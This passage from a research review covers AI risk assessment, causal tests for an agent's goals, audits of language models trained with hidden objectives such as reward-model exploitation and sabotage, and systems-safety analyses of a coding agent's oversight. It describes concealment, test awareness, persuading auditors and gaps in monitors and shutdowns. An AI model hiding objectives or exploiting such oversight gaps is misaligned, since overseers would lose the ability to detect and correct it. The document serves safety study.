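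Jackson and colleagues suggest that deciding whether a system has crossed a limit may require a different model from deciding which safeguard to buy. A model that covers only some of the possible scenarios may be good enough for comparing safeguards, but it probably underestimates the total risk, so it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Many of the workshop's participants therefore expected the field to need several models.

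There is no good way to check the results of either method. Researchers can compare flood models with flood records, but the AI catastrophes these methods model have not happened, and the models are meant to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues recommend testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI system's help and compare the result with the risk model's estimate.

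### The case against quantifying loss of control

Both methods were first developed for cases where people use AI to attack something. They are much harder to apply to loss of control, where the AI system itself may be the source of the danger. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that every stage of the calculation fails in this case. There is no established way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of propensities are too immature to supply reliable inputs. Jakub Kryś, a co-author, also helped build the scenario models of cyberattacks, so the objection does not come from people who reject quantification in general.

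The lack of past cases would be manageable on its own. Severe reactor accidents are rare too, so analysts estimate their risk by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. An AI assessor could try to do the same by counting how often models in tests take each step towards loss of control. This requires a list of the steps and trustworthy data on what models tend to do, and Carlucci and colleagues find that both are also missing.

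A clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose companies have run capable agents for three years without a catastrophe. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 63% every year, they would have had about a one in twenty chance of getting through all three years, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. They could also infer little from the record about next year's more capable agents.

Barrett and Baum (2017) made an early attempt to map the steps that could lead to an AI takeover, using fault trees. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) mapped one pathway to a sudden loss of control and another to a gradual one. In the sudden version, which Chin took from a work of fiction, a superintelligent system creates bioweapons and builds drones. In the gradual version, AI displaces human workers until people can no longer afford what they need and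 lose their autonomy.

Chin gives no probabilities and does not claim that the pathways are complete. Chin also explains that researchers have produced few concrete scenarios for a sudden loss of control because most of them focus on preventing superintelligence or making its goals safe. They doubt that anything later in the pathway would stop it. If they are right, a more detailed event tree would add little, because nearly all the risk would lie in the first one or two branches.

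Gradual loss of control is difficult for a different reason. Carlucci and colleagues note that event trees need a clear triggering event, which a gradual process may not have.

### Whether rough numbers still help

Wisakanto and colleagues reasonably reply that people often don't need a precise probability to make a decision. For example, two assessors might consider an outcome that would kill at least 500 million people, and one might put its probability at one in 300,000 per year and the other at one in 300. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, but the expected number of deaths is at least about 1,700 a year on the first and 1.7 million on the second, so both assessors would probably support strict precautions. The framework's risk level for the outcome is 7 on the first estimate and 8 on the second.

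The bands can obscure a large reduction in risk. In the same example, a safeguard that made the catastrophe 1,000 times less likely would lower the risk level by only one. A regulator would learn little from the report card about whether the safeguard was worth having.

The bands can also make estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose a pathway has five steps, and the assessors know the probability of each only to within a factor of ten. The lowest and highest possible values for the whole pathway could then differ by a factor of up to 100,000. Reporting the result as a single band only a factor of ten wide hides most of that uncertainty. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may not be perfectly reproducible, and they list better ways of showing uncertainty as future work.

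Written assumptions are easier to defend than the numbers. If a company writes that its agent can't obtain another employee's password, an outsider can test the claim, and the company can revisit it when the agent gets a new tool. This is useful even if nobody can say whether the resulting risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million. Carlucci and colleagues' objection is therefore strong against using a calculated probability of loss of control as a safety limit, but much weaker against tracing the pathways and recording what each one depends on.

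Jackson and colleagues add that models can be useful even when their totals differ widely, as long as they rank the same safeguards as most effective. But this agreement is reassuring only if the models don't share a flaw. Two models that fix an attacker's probabilities in advance could both rank the wrong defence first, as the event tree did in the earlier example with three routes.

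## Finding a goal by causal means: formal definitions and an audit of a planted objective

Unlike ordinary Bayesian networks, causal influence diagrams include an agent's choice and the goal behind it. If researchers can find out by experiment what goal a system is pursuing, they can use causal analysis to study hazards that come from that goal as well as those that come from broken parts.

### Goals in a causal diagram

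A causal influence diagram is a Bayesian network with three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent things that happen with some probability, decision nodes represent an agent's choices, and utility nodes represent how good the result is for the agent. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it chooses. The analyst works out which choice has the highest expected utility instead of assigning probabilities to the decision. In the earlier password example, an analyst with a correct diagram would predict that the agent turns to the other agent with wider permissions once the company deletes all saved passwords.

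The diagrams also separate aims from side effects. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. A chain of arrows runs from Bob's decision through the insurance payment to his utility, while the chain from his decision to the car ends there. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. An analyst can therefore rule out some intentions from the diagram alone, but a path shows only that an intention is possible.

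To draw such a diagram, the analyst has to know which parts of the system make decisions and what those decisions are for. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find this out by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, heading right works only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. It will also switch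 if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

The mouse responds to changes in the ice and in the cheese, so the experimenters don't yet know whether it wants the cheese or just likes a particular square. They can find out by giving it cheese regardless of where it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The experiment therefore distinguishes a final goal from an instrumental one.

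A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error in the same way, since the policy usually stays fixed once training ends. Fully testing such a system would require retraining it under changed conditions, which is expensive for a large model.

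Kenton and colleagues also show how a plausible diagram can mislead. Earlier researchers had proposed a content recommender that maximises predicted clicks, taken from a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. They concluded from their diagram that the recommender would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, and the original diagram fits both versions of the system.

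### Testing an intention

Ward and colleagues apply the same idea to single outcomes. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that growth is worth 10 to Alice and the effort of watering subtracts 1. Watering then gives her 9 and doing nothing gives her 0. If the plants were certain to grow whatever she did, doing nothing would give her 10, which is at least as good as the 9 from watering, so growth was an intended outcome. Watering also makes the path wet. If the path were certain to get wet anyway, doing nothing would still give her 0, which is less than 9, so the wet path was a side effect.

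In general, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y held at the values it takes under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. U is the agent's utility and E the expected value. The second condition keeps the wet path out of the set. The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons at once. Someone who gives to charity to help people, to impress friends and to save tax might still give if one of these benefits were guaranteed anyway.

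Testers can't directly observe an AI system's utility, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, in which the tester fixes an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always does what is best for its goal, however the tester changes its environment, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

They illustrate the test with two agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. The first agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. The second agent had trained with coins in many places. It changed course when the coin moved, so it had intended to get the coin.

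Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in a few conversations. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Its first answer therefore met the definition of intending to get the user to seek medical help.

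In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or the extra sentence may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The test is reliable only if the tester's causal model matches the system's and the tester can change one outcome without changing anything else that matters. The second condition is hard to meet with a language model because every intervention is also a new prompt.

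### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Both definitions are binary. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

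The calculation starts from a candidate goal. For each level of success that a system with this goal could reach, the analyst takes the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. The analyst then picks whichever of these model policies best predicts the real behaviour, and compares it with a uniform guess:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

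Here π is the system's actual policy, π* is one of the model policies, the sum runs over the decisions D, and n is the number of options at each decision.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. One that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options, and so would one that always ran away from it, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

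If the goal is unknown, the analyst can calculate the score for every goal in some class and take the highest. These goals must be defined over particular variables, and the result depends heavily on which ones the analyst picks. A system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. If a system pursues something the analyst didn't think to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

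Goals that are easy to satisfy are also hard to detect. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area that an agent had to reach on a small grid, the score for the agent's true goal fell, because more policies would have reached the target anyway. An AI agent whose goal is easy to satisfy during testing might therefore leave little evidence of it. The method also requires running different policies in the system's environment, and the published experiments used only the small grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that looking inside a neural network might eventually work better, but in 2024 they thought that research was still at an early stage.

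### The planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tried several ways of finding a model's goal, including looking inside the network. They trained a model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, according to the company's *Natural language autoencoders*.

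The objective concerned reward models, which stand in for human raters by scoring a language model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues planted it. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases, and finally to hide that it was doing so. They left five biases out of the second stage to test whether the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models or only a set of separate habits.

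Three of the four teams found the objective. Two of the techniques that Marks and colleagues tested make the model speak as somebody other than the assistant it was trained to be. In one, the model writes the user's next message, which revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. In the other, the model continues a text about "the assistant" in the third person, which revealed something in 11.4%. Marks and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

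*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents in July 2025. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability methods, which read a network's internal activity, and a search through the training data. The researchers had developed the agents on this problem, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

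Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in December 2025 with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Their model also exploited the held-out biases, and after the last stage of training it almost never confessed, even to a questioner who already knew the secret. Both techniques that had worked on the original model failed. The sparse autoencoder did better. One feature became active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or added needless decimal places, and when it read the synthetic documents about biases. This suggests that habits that look unrelated share a mechanism. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not know whether an auditor would have recognised what it meant.

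### Later audits

One planted objective is a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

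| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
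| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate on the easier targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets given the stronger form of concealment training, they did three or four percentage points worse than ordinary chat. These results are less favourable to interpretability than Anthropic's result from July 2025, although the agents and targets were different.

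The agent itself caused some of the failures. One target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool can produce the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right hypothesis, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

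In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these got lost among the rest. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the auditor knew to look for sabotage.

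Interpretability researchers have also had good results finding planted secrets. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On a set of secret-keeping models, these oracles beat every earlier method that uses a model's internals, and on two of three tasks they matched or beat the best methods that don't. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses differences in output probabilities to find words related to what a model learned in fine-tuning. For the reward-model objective, the words included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the planted biases.

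*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the causal tests described earlier. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and defending Ptolemy's astronomy. They then found internal features tied to each objective and suppressed them. The models stopped expressing the objectives altogether on prompts that had always brought them out. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour disappeared, but they already knew which prompts to use.

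### What a clean audit is worth

These methods can provide strong evidence that a hidden objective exists. An auditor can check for a suspected objective by prompting the model or suppressing a feature. It is much harder to show that a model has no hidden objective, which a company needs to do before release. Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic has cited its audits as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage the company.

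The success rates from *AuditBench* give a rough idea of how strong such evidence is. The agent's success rate, averaged over the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose that one in ten new models has a hidden objective and that auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 5% if the audit is as sensitive as it was on the easiest group, but only to about 8% if it is as sensitive as it was on the hardest.

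Even these figures may not carry over to a real audit. In all these experiments the designers knew what they had planted, so they could tell when an auditor had found it, but developers of a new model have no known answer to check against. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the target, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour also helps with behaviour that arises naturally. Planted behaviour may be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of the network, while a goal that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out.

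The formal tests have a similar limitation. A tester can hold the growth of Alice's plants fixed only after thinking of growth as a possible aim, and can measure goal-directedness only towards variables that somebody has listed. Causal methods can therefore confirm or reject a goal only once somebody suspects it. Internal features and words such as "chocolate" are useful mainly as clues to goals that nobody had thought of.

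### From the goal to its routes

An assessor can know a system's goal without knowing all the ways the system may pursue it, just as a chess player can know that Stockfish aims to win without knowing how it will do so. The rebuilt Llama model exploited biases that its trainers had left out when they trained it to exploit others. An auditor who had correctly identified its aim, but knew only the biases used in that training, would have missed the ones left out.

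But knowing the goal does narrow the search. Someone who knows that a model tries to please reward models can look for every place where a reward model's score matters and ignore most other parts of the company. In adversarial risk analysis, a reliable audit would remove much of the uncertainty about the agent's goals. The analyst could then simulate how the agent would respond to each safeguard, provided the list of the agent's options was complete.

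A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues also supports guarding the few points that all routes to a target pass through. If a system's decisions can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the system must be at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. Suppose an agent can send a company's data outside only through one network gateway. If it is trying to get the data out, its effect on the gateway traffic must give at least as much evidence of a goal as its effect on where the data ends up. The security team could therefore watch the gateway without predicting how the agent will obtain the data or who will receive it. This works only if there is no other gateway, and an agent with broad permissions might be able to open one.

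## Systems-safety analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company

Whether anyone would notice an agent opening a second gateway depends on the company around it, such as who reads the logs, who sets the agent's permissions and who can shut it down. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues examined such a company using three methods from systems safety, a field in which engineers study how a whole organisation keeps a dangerous process under control, as well as which parts might break.

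The company is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues based on material published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on laws and on research on controlling untrusted models. Its engineers use an AI agent that writes code and can change the company's codebase and infrastructure, possibly including the systems that train and test future models. The company limits access to its most sensitive files, monitors the agent's sessions automatically and has people review its code. It also runs at least some agents in sandboxes (closed-off environments with restricted permissions) and investigates staff reports of worrying behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues examined whether people could still lose control of the agent despite these safeguards.

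### Why they set aside the classical techniques

Fault trees, event trees and bow tie diagrams trace a harm to the failure of individual parts, so an analyst can miss dangers that arise when properly working parts interact. FMEA has the same weakness. HAZOP needs a process with well-defined stages and a clear account of what each stage should do. Carlucci and colleagues judged HAZOP a poor fit for a system that may work against its overseers. They also rejected numerical risk models for lack of data.

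A search for broken parts can miss causes of an accident, as the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery shows. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) recounts that a safety drum was too small, the control board gave operators inaccurate information, trailers stood too close to a hazardous unit, and the company's culture discouraged staff from reporting problems. Few of the causes were random breakdowns. Software adds to the difficulty, because a program can cause an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended.

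Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In a chemical plant, for example, a controller (a person or a program) has to keep the pressure in a reactor below a limit. The controller gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of what is happening inside the reactor. If that model is wrong, an accident can happen even if nothing has broken. In Leveson's theory, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), risk therefore depends on how well the controls enforce the limit, not on the probability that a part fails. Two of the three methods, STECA and STPA, build on STAMP.

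Carlucci and colleagues set aside the classical techniques on principle and did not try them on the same company, so their study can't show that a good fault tree would have missed what they found. They compared their results only with tests of the model itself, such as capability evaluations, which would not reveal that a company's approval process is too slow.

### STECA: gaps in the published plans

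Engineers use System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) at the start of a project, when all they have is a document describing how people will operate the system. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' safety frameworks and risk reports and the laws that apply to the companies. For each control action in it, they recorded who performs the action, what it acts on, and what feedback that person or program receives, which produced a table of 21 rows. Where they couldn't find in the sources who governs a safeguard, they recorded a gap rather than guessing. They found about 50 points where the plans were incomplete or inconsistent.

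The published plans are fairly detailed about everyday safeguards such as access controls, sandboxes, monitoring and code review. Most of the open questions there are about quantities, for example whether a delay of 30 minutes before a person reviews a suspicious session is short enough when the agent works quickly. The plans are much thinner on who is in charge. They describe four control actions without naming anyone to carry them out:

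- keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model, or giving its work to another, when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The rules that the everyday safeguards enforce have a related gap. The plans describe a list of commands that the agent may run without asking, but not who writes it, so nobody is clearly responsible for noticing how it changes over time. Because code reviewers look at one change at a time, they could approve a hundred small exceptions that together give the agent far more freedom than anyone would have granted at once.

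Carlucci and colleagues also report that the plans name an executive who can approve internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can cut that use back. The imbalance is probably smaller than they suggest, because another row of their table lists the same executive as making decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. But the plans don't name anyone who can pause or restrict a model already in use.

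A company may have filled gaps that appear in its published plan, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed owners may exist. They then compared the plans with outside evidence, including operational research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. The requirements marked unknown show what companies would have to disclose before an outsider could check their controls.

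### STPA: from a loss to a late stop command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that an organisation refuses to accept. The analyst lists the system states that would lead to those losses in the worst conditions, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Next, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst explains how each of these could happen.

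Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses and eight hazards. Their diagram has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The agent is a controller because it issues commands that change the codebase, but the engineer and the safety team also control it. One path through the analysis starts from hazard H-4:

| Step | What the analysis contains |
|---|---|
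| Loss | People lose control over the company's internal infrastructure or codebase |
| Hazard H-4 | The safeguards don't match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use |
| Safety constraint | The safeguards must always match or exceed them. If they fall behind, the company must notice and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| Control action | The safety team shuts down a running copy of the agent |
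| Unsafe control action | The team shuts it down too late, after it has produced harmful output |
| Loss scenarios | The team sees the danger but the approval procedure takes too long, or the warning reaches the team late |

Both scenarios can occur without any part of the system breaking. The stop command works, the monitor raises the alarm and everyone follows the procedure, but the delays add up to more than the time available, so the command takes effect too late to help.

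Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful change goes live 20 minutes after the agent writes it. A person sees the warning after 30 minutes and approving the shutdown takes another ten, so the command comes 20 minutes too late. Since even an instant decision would come ten minutes too late, training the safety team to react faster can't solve this. The company has to speed up the warning or hold back the agent's changes until the monitoring has caught up, and the analysis includes a safety constraint to that effect. In another scenario, automated systems have already picked up the harmful output, so stopping the agent no longer stops the damage.

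Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, had them verified, and used a second copy of the model to sort them into 35 general types. Besides delays, the types include staff assuming somebody else is handling a problem, staff growing used to false alarms, and a warning getting buried among routine data.

### FRAM: how working safeguards wear down

Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which isn't part of the STAMP family. According to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, the method starts from the premise that things go right and go wrong in basically the same way. Working conditions never quite match the instructions, so people adjust, and usually this is why the work gets done. An analyst using FRAM looks for ways that ordinary adjustments in several activities could combine (the "resonance" in the name) to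 produce a bad outcome.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. A developer sets the agent a task, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether the code enters the codebase, and monitors examine what the agent did. The other two functions supply the computing infrastructure and set the policies. For each function, an analyst can describe up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Two functions are connected when the output of one feeds into the other.

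The decision to accept code stands out in the resulting diagram because it depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the review policy and the monitor's risk score. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their monitoring runs after a session ends, so reviewers may accept the code before the risk score is available.

Carlucci and colleagues used this diagram to derive four patterns in which people could gradually lose control without any safeguard failing outright. In one, which they call correlated control drift, staff make exceptions to the agent's permissions, drop monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the same pressures, such as deadlines and fatigue from false alarms, weaken all the safeguards at once.

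A calculation with invented numbers shows why it is worse for all four safeguards to weaken than for one. Suppose that the developer's checks, the limits on the agent, code review and monitoring each miss one problem in ten, independently of one another. One problem in 10,000 then gets past all four. If monitoring alone starts missing three in ten, three problems in 10,000 get through. If all four start missing three in ten, 81 in 10,000 get through.

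Drift takes weeks or months, but replacing the agent's model can open a gap overnight, because the new model behaves differently while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. This could happen if staff get a new model before the company has finished testing it or updated the monitors.

In codebase saturation, the agent's own work becomes the standard for judging its later work. The agent reads the existing code before each task, and more and more of that code is its own. For example, it might habitually leave out a check on the size of uploaded files. After some months, most of the code lacks the check, the agent's tests don't cover it, and a reviewer who compares new code with old sees nothing unusual.

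The remaining pattern, rationale-anchored review, comes from the explanation the agent sends with its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation tends to confirm that the code does what the agent says instead of judging the code independently. More time wouldn't fix this, because a careful reviewer also reads the explanation.

Carlucci and colleagues dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management. They also had to change FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little compared with people, because an AI agent varies about as much as a person does, and at machine speed.

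FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had access only to published descriptions of how people are supposed to work. The four patterns are therefore plausible hypotheses. A company could test them with its own records, for instance by counting the permission exceptions it has granted and checking how old they are.

### Two earlier studies

Simon Mylius had already applied STPA to a similar agent in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Mylius took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, in which an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness to run experiments on secret code. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious. Mylius concentrated on the theft of intellectual property, while Carlucci and colleagues focused mainly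 on people losing control of the codebase.

Mylius started with 18 hazards from an existing threat model and examined one, the agent sending sensitive data out of the company. In one loss scenario, the developers responsible for the safeguards detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because the company is rushing to finish the research, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on it. In a second, the agent persuades the auditor to approve malicious work, and nobody checks the auditor's decision. A third begins with a software bug that leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset.

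The analysis revealed causes that the safety case had not spelled out, though the safety case was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. As evidence that the method takes a manageable amount of work, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They identified defects in the company's services, and Google estimated that finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned the reliability of ordinary software, so it provides little evidence about agents that pursue goals.

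*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes a more general approach, examining a simple arrangement in which people oversee a process that contains an AI system. It provides a table of prompts for analysing such arrangements. The prompts link properties of AI, such as deception, instrumental goals or awareness of its own situation, to the places where control could break down.

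In this framework, deception and unintended goals mostly count as mistakes in the overseer's model of the system. For example, the overseer may believe that testing has confirmed the system's good intentions, when the system behaved well because it recognised the test. Or the overseer may believe that training gave the system one goal when it gave it another, and the tests couldn't distinguish between them. This is a useful way to include goals in a hazard analysis because it prompts the analyst to ask what the overseer believes about the system and how the overseer would discover a mistake.

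Barrett and colleagues tried their table on an imaginary agent that reads suspects' chat messages for an intelligence agency and flags bomb threats. In one scenario, its developers have trained it to value privacy, so it fails to flag threats when doing so would identify someone. Another scenario shows that the hazard can be the overseers' correction rather than the agent's disobedience. The agent discovers better signs of a bomb plot than the keywords its overseers chose, and stops relying on the keywords. The overseers notice that it is disobeying and force it to use the keywords again, which makes an attack more likely to succeed.

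The table helps an analyst consider that an agent might have its own goal, but it doesn't help identify that goal. Barrett and colleagues say they don't attempt to solve alignment, and they leave open whether the framework would work for a superintelligent system. They suggest that if there is no effective way to control such a system, trying to draw one might at least persuade its designers not to build it.

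### How much depends on the analyst

Mylius found that a shutdown might come too late, and so did Carlucci and colleagues. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because all analysts using STPA must consider whether each command could come too late. The studies also aren't fully independent. Sean Fillingham co-wrote the studies by Carlucci and colleagues and by Barrett and colleagues, and both teams thank Mylius for advice.

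Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make an analyst's judgements open to inspection but don't remove them. For example, a shutdown that comes too late seems to belong under hazard H-6 (the agent works faster than its overseers can detect and respond), but their full table links it to H-4 and two other hazards instead. A second analyst might have classified it differently, and a company working through the hazards one by one might then fix different things.

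Researchers have measured this kind of inconsistency outside AI. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other systems-based methods. When analysts used STPA twice, each analyst's two sets of results agreed only weakly to moderately, and their accuracy was also weak to moderate. STPA identified the most risks, but its consistency and accuracy did not differ significantly from those of the other two methods.

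*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme and Stanton) examined how well 30 experts agreed with one another when using three methods for investigating accidents, including STAMP-CAST, STPA's sister method. Agreement was weak to moderate with all three, though significantly better with STAMP-CAST. The experts were explaining past accidents, and analysts trying to foresee accidents with a new kind of AI agent may well agree less.

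Using a language model in the analysis adds another source of error. Carlucci and colleagues warn that theirs may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they describe their results as candidates, not a complete list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted tools for hazard analysis and identifies hazards such as tampering with the system description, which steers the whole analysis. An AI company that asked its own model to list the dangers of its agent would have a similar problem, because the system under assessment would be helping to assess itself.

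Relying on public documents hindered Carlucci and colleagues less than they had expected. They found enough material to draw a plausible diagram, but not enough to confirm that any of the hazards exists at a real company. For the same reason, they did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, so the study would not help a safety manager who could fix only three of them decide which to choose.

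### Still a causal analysis

These methods still use causal analysis. Leveson writes that the new approach extends the old assumptions about causes rather than discarding them. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) states that STPA has the same goal as every other hazard analysis, to identify the scenarios that lead to hazards. The cause may be a slow committee or a mistaken belief instead of a burst pipe, but the analyst still has to specify the steps that lead to the hazard. STPA therefore removes the assumption that something must break, but the difficulty from the chess example remains.

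STPA does reduce that difficulty in one respect. Its hazards and safety constraints describe states of the system rather than routes to a harm. For example, Carlucci and colleagues list the constraint that the agent must have only the permissions its current task requires. An agent with fewer permissions has fewer routes to any harm, including routes that nobody has thought of. STPA also produces no total probability, so closing one route can't cause a misleading fall in the total, as it did when the company deleted its saved passwords. But without a total, the company can't tell how much safer it has become.

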